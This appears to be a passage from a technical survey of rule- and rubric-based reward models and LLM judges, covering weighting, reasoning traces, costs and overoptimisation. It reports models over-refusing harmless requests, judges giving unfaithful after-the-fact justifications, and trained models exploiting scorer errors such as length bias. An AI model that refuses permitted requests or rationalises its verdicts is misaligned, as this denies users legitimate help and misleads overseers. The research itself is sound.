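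A developer can work all this out before training starts, which isn't possible with a reward head or with a judge that is given the whole guideline. The formula applies the sign change, so it works even if the grader handles negation badly. When Bagaria and colleagues tested a judge on reversed medical criteria, its verdicts looked unrelated to its original ones. Multiplying the original verdicts by a negative weight would have reversed their effect exactly. A new item still depends on whether the grader interprets it correctly.

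Negative weights cause problems when the score is divided by the sum of the weights. In the example, the weights now add up to 3, so the detailed answer scores 2.0 on a scale that should end at 1. If the negative weights outweighed the positive ones, dividing by their sum would reverse the ranking. It is safer to reword the item as "is longer than two sentences" and keep the weight at +4, which gives totals of 4 and 10 and the same margin of −6. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, allow only non-negative weights because any negative item has a positive counterpart.

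It is easy to give a rubric item the wrong sign. Gunjal and colleagues have a language model write a rubric for each medical or scientific question and label every item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Pitfalls get a positive weight because they are supposed to describe good behaviour, as in "avoids misinformation". One published example does this by saying that the answer must not make a certain mistake about solubility. But another reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", which, taken literally, rewards an answer for leaving out a safety warning.

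### Adding rules to a scalar reward model

Mu and colleagues did not replace their scalar reward model. They kept one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and added the rules to its score:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grader, either for a single proposition or for a class such as "ideal refusal", which combines several propositions. The scalar model still scores qualities that are hard to write as rules.

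Suppose that answer $y_1$ follows the guideline better, but the scalar model prefers $y_2$ by $d$ points. The total reward ranks $y_1$ first only if

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(\phi_i(x,y_1) - \phi_i(x,y_2)\big) > d$$

Since each $\phi_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the left-hand side cannot exceed the sum of the absolute weights. If the scalar model's margin is larger than that sum, the scalar model determines the ranking regardless of the grader's output.

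Mu and colleagues tried weights set by hand: 1 for an ideal answer, 1/3 for one with small faults of style, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for one with forbidden content. Under these weights, a clean refusal beats a judgmental one by at most 1.33 points. If the scalar reward model scores the judgmental refusal 2 points higher, that refusal still ranks first. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the clean refusal's advantage under the rule to 13.3 points, which is enough to rank it first.

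They also fitted the weights to data. For each prompt, a language model wrote one ideal answer and three flawed ones, and the fitting procedure minimised

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

averaged over pairs. This loss is zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. In the example with a scalar lead of 2, the rules would therefore have to contribute 3. The fitted weights depend on the particular scalar model, so a developer who replaces that model should fit them again. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

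The table shows how often models trained with each reward refused in the ideal style when they should have refused. All runs used the same safety prompts.

| Reward | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|
| Scalar model alone | 0.0% |
| Scalar model plus rules, weights set by hand | 2.9% |
| Scalar model plus rules, the same weights times ten | 67.5% |
| Scalar model plus rules, fitted weights | 76.7% |
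| Rules alone on safety prompts, fitted weights | 74.4% |

The second and third rows have identical rules and differ only in the size of the weights, so the figure in the second row is most likely low because the scalar model outweighed the rules, not because the grader misread them. The measure of style uses the same propositions as the reward, so it is a poor measure of overall quality but a fair test of whether the rules took effect.

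Rules can also update an old reward model. When Mu and colleagues trained with a scalar model based on outdated safety labels, none of the refusals had the ideal style. Adding the rules, with the same starting model and prompts, raised that share to 75.2%.

The usual alternative is to collect new human comparisons under the new guideline. Mu and colleagues did this too, and the first model trained that way refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts had included a refusal marked as bad, so the scalar model had too few examples to learn that such refusals were wrong. They added more such examples and trained a second model. It was safer than the model trained with rules, but it still refused some harmless requests, such as one about stealing a base in baseball. In a human evaluation, it refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared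 with 3% for the model trained with rules.

### Who combines the verdicts

*Rubrics as Rewards* compares two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a program computes a weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, one judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation produced better models overall, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. But implicit aggregation loses the main advantage of splitting the guideline, because nobody can calculate how changing a label will affect the rating.

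Some rules should take priority over others, whatever the total score. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates hard rules, which the user's request states explicitly, from principles, which describe general qualities such as sound reasoning. In one case, the request is for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The paper's judge rejects the longer answer for breaking that limit, although two other judges preferred it for its detail. A weighted sum can guarantee this priority only if the hard rule's weight is greater than the combined weight of all the principles, so a hard rule set against five principles weighted 1 each would need a weight above 5.

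Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, compare two answers on one criterion at a time. The judge first lists how the answers differ, then writes weighted criteria about those differences. For each criterion $k$ it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program computes

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the brief Python answer gets +2 for length (weight 4), −2 for topic order (weight 3), and +1 for naming a place to get help (weight 1). Its score is (8 − 6 + 1)/8, or about 0.38. Graded verdicts can separate two answers that both pass an item, whereas 0-or-1 verdicts would give them the same score on that item.

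During training, every answer in a group is compared with one randomly chosen member of the group. Programs add a fixed amount $\gamma$ for each requirement they can check, such as a word limit, if the answer meets it, and subtract $\gamma$ if it doesn't. Two answers can differ by at most 4 in $s$, and passing a check instead of failing it makes a difference of $2\gamma$, so a single check is certain to decide the ranking only if $\gamma$ is greater than 2. Combining checks with judgement is common. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, concludes that rubric rewards complement automatic checks rather than just replacing them.

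In this system, the developer writes a meta-rubric, a guide to writing criteria. An edit to it can change a verdict only by changing the criteria that the judge writes. The developer can still inspect each verdict, but the effect of an edit is harder to predict than in the four-item example.

### Gains over scalar reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of checklists with scalar reward models. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored two answers to each request from 0 to 100 on every item, and small programs helped score items such as "contains the word 'dense'". The researchers took a weighted average of the item scores and used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the higher-scoring answer.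 They then repeated the training with preferred answers chosen by two scalar models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM.

The table compares models trained with rules to models trained with scalar rewards. Where a paper used several scalar reward models, the table shows the best result. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether answers meet the constraints in a request, and AlpacaEval compares models' answers on general requests.

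| Work | Test | Scalar reward | Reward with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Safety and usefulness combined, human ratings | 95.8 | 97.1 |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | FollowBench, all constraints met | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | IFEval | 76.0 | 79.5 |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | InFoBench | 83.5 | 83.0 |
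| Jia and colleagues | Average of five tests | 68.4 | 71.3 |

Checklists did better on explicit constraints, and Skywork-Reward did better on general requests, so the title of Viswanathan and colleagues' paper is too broad. Almost three-quarters of the gain in the last row comes from one test, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4.

*OpenRubrics* also reports an average gain of 8.4 points in judging accuracy, but the comparison is with other generative judges. *Rubrics as Rewards* has no trained scalar model among its baselines. Its gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, are relative to a judge that rates answers without a rubric.

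None of the scalar models in these comparisons received the checklist or rubric. Pitis and colleagues showed that a scalar head can learn to use written criteria, so a fair test would give it the same items. The graders were also often larger than the scalar models. Jia and colleagues address the difference in size by using Qwen3-8B as both their judge and the base of a scalar model, a version of Skywork-Reward. Their system averages 82.6% over four tests of judging accuracy, compared with 77.6% for the scalar model. But the scalar model scores higher on two of the four tests, and another Skywork-Reward model of the same size, based on Llama, averages 84.3%.

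The 8-billion-parameter judge was weakest on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, where a rubric might seem most useful. It scored 26.9% there, compared with 92.9% on maths. Writing the rule as a separate item doesn't help if the judge can't tell whether the answer satisfies it.

Comparing the same judge with and without a rubric gives better evidence of the rubric's effect. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained a model on a judge's scores, the model met all the constraints in 70.3% of FollowBench cases if the judge had no checklist, 73.8% if it had one, and 75.3% if programs also helped with the scoring. In one example, which asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, the scores were 95.2 and 0.

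Gunjal and colleagues' results on HealthBench separate the rubric from another source of help, a reference answer for each training prompt.

| | Judge without a rubric | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

The rubric helped in both rows, though by half as much when a reference answer was available. A stronger model wrote these rubrics, so some of the gain could come from that model's medical knowledge. That part is probably small, because rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote without reference answers still led to a score of 31.9%. HealthBench itself grades answers against rubrics, which may favour a model trained the same way.

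### Experiments that change only the rules

A rise in benchmark scores doesn't show that the text of the rules caused it. Four of the works include something close to an experiment that changes only the rules.

| Work | Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Rules added to the reward | Refusals in the ideal style | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Checklists written from the faults of sample answers instead of from the request alone | FollowBench, all constraints met | 72.8% | 75.3% |
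| Gunjal and colleagues | Pitfalls removed from the rubrics | HealthBench | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | Meta-rubric refined by automated search | RewardBench 2, judging accuracy | 85.4% | 90.7% |

Only the first row measures the behaviour the changed rules describe. It is good evidence that written rules can determine what a model learns. The other rows measure overall quality. Removing the pitfalls may well have changed how often answers contained those mistakes, but the HealthBench total can't show it. The confused signs may also have made the pitfalls less useful. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8%. The weights therefore hardly seem to matter for this benchmark, although they can decide individual rankings.

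Jia and colleagues kept the prompt around the meta-rubric the same, so the 5.3-point gain must come from the text of the principles. But the search chose edits that improved agreement with about 2,000 human preferences, so the experiment shows that some principles predict ordinary preferences better than others. A developer who wants an unusual standard needs to know whether the judge would follow principles that contradict those preferences.

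Two of the methods for writing rubrics automatically would remove such principles. Liu, Xu and colleagues show a language model the preferred and rejected answers, ask it for a rubric that explains the difference, and keep the rubric only if it leads to the recorded preference. They then train their judge on the rubrics they kept, so it never sees a rubric that favours the rejected answer. By the earlier argument about training losses, the judge could fit this data by learning a general preference and ignoring the rubric. Shen and colleagues discard any rubric item that favours a weak model's answer over a strong model's. If the strong model tends to write longer answers, this filter might discard "prefer brevity".

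None of these works reverses a rule and retrains the model. With explicit weights, a researcher could easily do this by changing the sign of one item, such as the short apology in Mu and colleagues' guideline, and checking whether the trained model stops apologising.

### When rules interact

A weighted sum gives an item the same value whatever the rest of the answer contains. Many guidelines don't work like that. Take the rule "apologise if and only if you refuse", with one item for apologising and one for refusing. Write $s(a,b)$ for the total score, where $a$ is 1 if the answer apologises and $b$ is 1 if it refuses. The rule requires both $s(1,1)$ and $s(0,0)$ to be higher than both $s(1,0)$ and $s(0,1)$. But in any weighted sum,

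$$s(1,1) + s(0,0) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)$$

so no choice of weights can satisfy it.

Mu and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They use separate weights for requests that call for a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or an ordinary answer. They also multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions to get the probability of a class such as "ideal", so an answer scores well on that class only if it meets all the requirements. A developer could also write one item that states the whole condition, but then the grader has to work out the interaction, and the formula no longer shows its effect.

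Overlapping items cause a different problem. If the Python rubric also contained "gets to the point quickly" with a weight of 4, brevity would in effect count twice. Shen and colleagues describe the cost with a ratio:

$$\frac{(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\mu})^2}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ measures how strongly each item tends to favour the better answer, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the items' errors vary and how correlated they are. A higher ratio means a lower upper bound on the chance of a wrong verdict. Two independent items, each with $\mu = 0.5$, a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, give a ratio of 0.5. A third independent item of the same quality raises it to 0.75, but an exact copy of one of the first two lowers it to 0.45, because the copy adds no information and gives one item's mistakes more influence.

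Shen and colleagues correct for correlated items by estimating the correlations from the items' verdicts and giving overlapping items less weight, which requires no human labels. On JudgeBench, a GPT-4o judge with their refined rubrics scored 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with the corrected weights, a difference of about 12 pairs. The quality of the items mattered much more. The same judge scored 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote from the prompt alone. The lower score is worse than guessing, perhaps partly because two answers that pass the same generic items get the same total, so neither wins.

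A grader that reads the whole specification at once can, in principle, account for exceptions and overlaps. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, and the judges that Weng and colleagues tested on strict and lenient safety policies. But such a grader has to apply many rules correctly at the same time. If it applied each of 15 rules with 93.6% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would apply all 15 correctly only 37% of the time.

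A reward built from separate items can tolerate grading errors better, because a mistake on one item changes the total by only that item's weight. Mu and colleagues used 15 propositions for firm refusals, and their combined reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in just 0.28% of comparisons. This test was easy because they had used the same graders to select the answers. But Gunjal and colleagues' success with implicit aggregation, which considers all the rules together, suggests that this approach can work better when the rubric has only seven or eight items.

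## What written reasoning adds and what it costs

RewardAnything ranks 81.9% of pairs correctly on RABench when it reasons in writing first, and 73.9% when Yu and colleagues switch the reasoning off. Without the reasoning, accuracy falls by seven or eight points on chat, coding and safety prompts, and by 14 on maths. This comparison is the most direct evidence that reasoning helps a judge apply a supplied rule, because the model, the rules and the answers are the same in both conditions.

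The drop probably overstates how much written reasoning helps. RewardAnything was trained to write its reasons before judging, and its training reward gave credit for doing so. With reasoning switched off, it has to judge in a way it was never trained to. A judge trained from the start to answer without reasoning might score much higher than 73.9%.

This also helps explain why the result is compatible with PrincipleBench, where the one-token scorer from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA beat their reasoning version by nearly eight points. The one-token scorer was trained to answer immediately, and it has a larger base model. Its task was probably easier too, since deciding whether one answer avoids repetition takes less reasoning than ranking a list under an unfamiliar rule.

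The same two NVIDIA scorers give some idea of where reasoning helps. The table shows their accuracy by category on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Category | One-token scorer | Reasoning version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 85.3% | 80.4% | −4.9 |
| Safety (RM-Bench) | 96.9% | 95.5% | −1.4 |
| Knowledge (JudgeBench) | 74.0% | 74.6% | +0.6 |
| Maths (JudgeBench) | 82.1% | 85.7% | +3.6 |
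| Code (RM-Bench) | 70.4% | 77.0% | +6.6 |
| Coding (JudgeBench) | 81.0% | 90.5% | +9.5 |
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 81.9% | 92.0% | +10.1 |
| Reasoning (JudgeBench) | 74.5% | 85.7% | +11.2 |

The reasoning version does better when a judge can check an answer by solving the problem, but hardly better when the check depends on factual knowledge. If this pattern holds for supplied rules, reasoning should help a judge more in applying "every step of the proof must be valid" than in applying "avoid jargon".

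But a judge that writes before its verdict can still be worse at judging correctness than a scalar model. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, on compatible data from the same base model, Gemma-2-27B. On a test with checkable answers, the scalar model scored 66.7% and the judge 59.8%. The judge did much better on the RMB benchmark (69.0% against 57.9%) and slightly better on average over four tests (69.9% against 68.6%). NVIDIA's reasoning version started from Qwen3-32B, which had already been trained to solve problems at length, while Gemma-2 had not. A written critique may help with correctness only if the base model can solve the problem in writing.

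### Faithful traces and verdicts justified afterwards

A reasoning trace is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that determined the verdict. If something else determined it, such as the length or position of an answer, the trace is a rationalization. A trace written before the verdict can still be unfaithful, because the model may already lean towards one answer before writing and then produce reasons that fit.

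A trace can also be correct without being faithful. It might list the reasons a careful person would give, even though the judge would have picked the same answer just because it came first. The measurements below compare traces with reference reasons, so they test whether the stated reasons are good but not whether the trace is faithful.

A judge that compares two answers can easily be right for a bad reason. Suppose it has sound reasons in a share $s$ of cases and is always right in those, and that in the rest it guesses, with a probability $g$ of being right. The share of its correct verdicts that rest on unsound reasons is then

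$$u = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

With two answers to choose from, $g$ is 0.5. If $s$ is also 0.5, the judge is right 75% of the time, but a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. On a maths problem where a guess succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only 0.1% of correct answers would be lucky.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured this difference using the written human feedback in HelpSteer3. A language model extracted the main arguments from the human and judge critiques and measured how much the two sets of arguments overlapped. In one example, the judge correctly prefers the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It praises that answer's structure and calls both answers factually correct, but the human reviewer had rejected the second for historical errors.

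When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. The paper's summary gives a range of 20% to 30%, but the last two figures are higher. On maths problems, correct answers with invalid solutions were extremely rare. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, which fits the assumption that sound reasons lead to the right verdict.

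These percentages are rough. The Alibaba team labelled 49 critiques themselves, and the measure agreed with 45 of the labels. The measure also counts a judge's critique as flawed if the judge found a good reason that the reviewers didn't mention. Asking a language model whether a critique is sound worked much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 36 of the 49 labels and GPT-4o-mini with only 13, so plausible reasoning can evidently mislead another model as well as a person.

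The team then added the quality of the critique to the training reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\,R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critique overlaps enough with the human one and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. A correct verdict still gets a reward of 1 if its critique doesn't match the human one, and more if it does. Two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, predicted human preferences better when trained with this reward than with a reward for the verdict alone, and the lead became stable after about 70 training steps. Human critiques are expensive, so the team also trained a scalar reward model to predict the reward for a judge's critiques when there is no human critique to compare them with.

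### Criteria written without seeing the answers

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, tried to prevent after-the-fact justification in the training examples. A large Qwen model produced these examples in four steps. It listed the differences between two answers and marked each as material or immaterial, wrote criteria, applied each criterion to both answers, and chose a winner. It wrote the criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without seeing the full answers at that step, which made it harder to fit the criteria to an answer it already favoured. The separation is incomplete, because the list quotes passages from both answers. It also applies only to the training examples, since the finished judge reads both answers from the beginning and carries out all four steps in one pass.

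Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that multiplies two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reference evidence has $K$ items, and $s_{ij}$ measures how strongly the judge's claim $i$ matches reference item $j$, from 0 to 1. Each claim can match only one item, and only the first $K$ claims count. Suppose there are four reference items and the judge makes six claims. The first three match with strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fourth matches nothing. The reward is 2.4/4 = 0.6 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without the limit on claims, the judge learned to list 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

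The next table shows results on HelpSteer3 pairs on which the human annotators agreed. Evidence recall is the share of reference reasons that the judge found.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Right verdict without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from the examples | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict alone | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarded for verdict and evidence | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

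Rewarding only the verdict made the judge slightly more accurate but made its stated reasons much worse. But on RM-Bench, which includes wrong answers written in an attractive style, the same change lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 71.8%, so the judge probably relied more on superficial features than before.

The 4.6% is harder to interpret because a newer Qwen model, rather than a person, wrote the reference reasons for this test. The full version of the judge was trained to match similar evidence from an older Qwen model, so part of its advantage may come from having learned which reasons Qwen models tend to give.

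Neither project gives the judge a rule, but the middle row is relevant to judges that get one. RewardAnything's training also graded only the scores and the ranking, apart from checking that some reasoning was present, so its reasons could have drifted in the same way. It may be better protected than a pairwise judge because the correct order of a whole list is harder to guess. Ten answers have about 3.6 million possible orders. Partly correct rankings get partial credit, though, so lucky guesses are still rewarded to some extent. Nobody has measured how often its reasons are sound.

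### What a trace can and can't show

A judge's reasoning trace lets a developer find mistakes that a a single score wouldn't show. If the judge praises an answer for a passage it doesn't contain, a simple text search can catch the error. Chen and colleagues used such a check to discard training examples with false quotations. A trace can also show that the judge misread the rule, so the developer knows to reword it. With only a scalar score, the developer would have to infer these mistakes by changing the input and watching how the score changes.

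Traces are weaker evidence that the rule determined the verdict. The rule is in the judge's input, so the judge can repeat it whether or not it affected the verdict. Suppose a judge prefers the brief answer about learning Python under "prefer brevity" and writes that it is concise. Under "prefer full detail", it prefers the brief answer again and writes that a single sentence covers every detail a beginner needs. Both traces cite the rule and sound reasonable, and only comparing the two runs shows that the rule changed the wording of the justification but not the verdict.

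Liu and colleagues report a result suggesting that a critique can have little influence on the score that follows it. They tested a hybrid called CLoud, which writes a critique and then produces a number from a scalar head. When they sampled several critiques of the same answers, the text changed a lot but the scores varied little. The critiques could still accurately reflect how the model reached its scores if they expressed the same conclusion in different words. The scores would also vary little if the head mostly scored the answer and made little use of the critique.

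Stronger tests would change the trace. A tester could cut it short, or replace its argument with one for the other answer, and let the judge continue to a verdict. If the verdict never changes, the written argument probably didn't decide it. If it does change, the tester still has to reverse the written rule, because the argument can decide the verdict while applying the judge's own standard instead of that rule.

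### Time and tokens

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, scalar models took less than 0.1 seconds per benchmark task, while generative judges took more than 10 seconds. The one-token scorer generates a single token (a word or part of a word), while judges such as RewardAnything and R3 generate thousands. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, training took 24 hours for the one-token scorer, 30 for the Bradley–Terry model and 512 for the reasoning version, although the reasoning version is the smaller model. It had to generate eight judgements for every training example.

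To see what this means for a training run, take 10,000 prompts with eight answers each and a rubric of five items. If each call scores one answer on one item, the run needs

$$10{,}000 \times 8 \times 5 = 400{,}000 \text{ judgements}$$

We assume that a prompt and answer take up 1,000 tokens, a rule and its instructions 50, and a reasoning trace 2,000. We also assume that all three designs use a model the size of Qwen3-32B, and we use the prices Wang and colleagues quote for that model in September 2025, which are 1.8 cents per million tokens read and 7.2 cents per million tokens written.

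| Scorer | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price | Time with 100 judgements at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward head | 420 million | 0 | $7.56 | Under 7 minutes |
| Yes/no scorer | 420 million | 0.4 million | $7.59 | Under 7 minutes |
| Reasoning judge | 420 million | 800 million | $65.16 | Over 11 hours |

The last column assumes that a judgement takes as long as one of the benchmark tasks. The reasoning judge is at least 100 times slower but less than nine times as expensive. The gap in time is larger because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one after another, while the price of every design includes reading the input. The choice of base model can narrow the price gap further. At the prices quoted for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the yes/no scorer would cost about $42, nearly two-thirds as much as the reasoning judge.

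In reinforcement learning, the delay may matter more than the price, because the model being trained can't learn from its answers until the scores arrive. In this example, the judge writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about each answer, far more than the model being trained writes.

**Prompt caching** lowers the cost of processing input by reusing the model's internal results when several inputs begin with the same text. NVIDIA's scorers take the principle last, so the conversation can be processed once for all five principles. In the example, this cuts the input tokens processed per answer from 5,250 to 1,250. If reused tokens are free, the yes/no scorer's cost falls from $7.59 to $1.83, but the reasoning judge's falls only from $65.16 to $59.40 because caching doesn't shorten the traces. A judge that takes the rule first, like RewardAnything, has to process the answer again when the rule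 changes.

Giving the judge all five items in one call would cut the number of traces from 400,000 to 80,000, but each trace would then have to cover all five items, and the verdict on one item may depend on the others.

### Pairs and lists

Comparing answers in pairs multiplies all of this overhead, because the number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$, grows much faster than the number of answers, $n$. The table shows the calls needed for one prompt and one rule.

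| Answers | One at a time | Every pair | Every pair, both orders | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | 1 |

Doubling the number of answers from 8 to 16 doubles the compute needed to score them one at a time but more than quadruples the compute needed to compare every pair. With eight answers and five rules, a pairwise judge would make 1.4 million comparisons in the training run above, or 2.8 million if it judged each pair in both orders.

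A listwise judge needs only 50,000 calls. Yu and colleagues point out that the number of tokens still grows with the length of the list, because the judge has to read and score every answer. But it reads each answer once per rule, while a pairwise judge rereads each answer for every other answer it is compared with. Jia and colleagues compromise by comparing one randomly chosen answer with each of the others in the group, which takes $n-1$ comparisons.

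### Running the judge several times

A generative judge can use extra computation to become more accurate. Liu and colleagues run DeepSeek-GRM several times on the same answers, shuffle the answers each time, and add up the scores. Eight scores from 1 to 10 give a total between 8 and 80, which makes ties less common. The table shows average accuracy over their four benchmarks.

| Runs | Adding up all scores | Adding up the runs that a second model rates best |
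|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The second model is a scalar reward model that predicts whether a set of principles and its critique led to the right result. Using it to keep the better half of eight runs worked better than adding up the scores from 32 runs.

This table shows a larger gain from voting than many users would see. The single run in the first row samples its words at random. If the judge always chooses the most probable next word, one run scores 69.9%, so eight ordinary votes add only 0.7 points and 32 add 1.1. DeepSeek-GRM also writes its own principles, which differ from run to run. A judge that receives a fixed rule has one fewer source of variation and may gain less from voting. A scalar head gives the same score every time, so voting adds nothing.

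There is a limit to what voting can correct. Suppose that the right answer's lead over the wrong one varies between runs, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the runs are independent and the lead is roughly normally distributed, the probability that $k$ runs together give the right order is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.5, a single run is right 69% of the time, eight runs 92% and 32 runs 99.8%. When it is −0.5, the same numbers of runs are right 31%, 8% and 0.2% of the time.

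Voting across repeated runs reduces a judge's random error but not its systematic error. If the judge's default preference outweighs the supplied rule on average, extra runs make the vote more likely to follow that preference. To find out whether voting would help, a developer should first reverse the rule and check which way the average margin moves.

### When a judge is cheaper than new labels

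The usual alternative to a written rule is to collect new comparisons and retrain a scalar model whenever the standard changes. Let $L$ be the cost of the labels, $T$ the cost of retraining, and $d$ the extra cost of one judgement by the reasoning judge. The judge is cheaper as long as the number of judgements made under each rule, $J$, satisfies

$$J < \frac{L + T}{d}$$

Suppose that each change of rule requires 10,000 comparisons at $1 each and that a GPU costs $2 an hour. Retraining takes 30 hours on eight GPUs, as it did for NVIDIA's Bradley–Terry model, so $T$ is $480 and the total cost of a change is $10,480. From the training example, $d$ is the price of writing 2,000 tokens, or $0.000144. The break-even point is therefore about 73 million judgements, or 182 training runs of the size described above, which few developers would do under one rule.

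The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption | Judgements per rule at break-even | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 73 million | 182 |
| A language model writes the labels for 1 cent each | 4 million | 10 |
| The judge votes over 32 runs | 2.3 million | 6 |
| The judge costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written | 316,000 | 0.8 |

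The last row uses the prices that Wang and colleagues list for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in September 2025. At those prices, new human labels would pay for themselves within a single training run. There is also the cost of training a judge, which was about $8,200 for NVIDIA's reasoning version at $2 per GPU-hour. Under the original assumptions, the developer would recover that cost at the first change of rule.

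The calculation assumes that the judge applies the new rule as well as a scalar model trained on labels for it. It also leaves out delay. Editing a rule takes minutes and collecting labels can take weeks, so including delay would favour the judge. New labels can have side effects. In Mu and colleagues' study, the model trained on new human comparisons refused more harmless requests than the one trained with rules.

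A scalar head or yes/no scorer that reads the rule would avoid most of both costs, because a new rule requires neither a new dataset nor a long trace. Training NVIDIA's one-token scorer cost about $400 at the assumed price. Whether such a scorer can replace the reasoning judge depends on how well it follows the new rule. A developer could test this by having people label 500 pairs under that rule, half of them chosen so that the rule opposes the scorer's default preference. At $1 a pair, the test would cost $500, a twentieth of the cost of the full dataset.

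## Failures of each approach when its scores are used for training

A test on 500 labelled pairs measures how well a scorer follows a rule on answers that already exist. Training then produces new answers, and those the scorer overrates become more common. As a result, a scoring error too rare to notice in the test can affect most of what the trained model writes.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far this goes. Suppose the developer subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best possible trained model then gives each answer the probability

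$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. If one kind of answer scores $\Delta$ points above another, training multiplies its odds by up to $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Say that one answer in 1,000 breaks the rule in a way the scorer misses, and scores 1 point above all the others. The test set would contain about one such answer. With $\beta = 0.2$, the fully trained model gives such answers 13% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives them 96% of the time.

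The formula also shows why a rule must do more than weaken a default preference. In the earlier example, "prefer brevity" cut the detailed Python answer's lead from 2.0 to 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.5 still multiplies the detailed answer's odds by about 148. A model that initially wrote each answer half the time would end up writing the detailed one more than 99% of the time.

Scoring errors that always favour the same feature add up during training, while random errors push the model in different directions and partly cancel.

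### Length and style in scalar reward heads

Length and formatting are the best-known features of this sort. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures their influence by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and writing each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt, including three hard ones in which the incorrect answer has the longer or more formatted style. Skywork-Reward, then among the strongest scalar models, scored the correct answer higher in only 46.6% of hard cases, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

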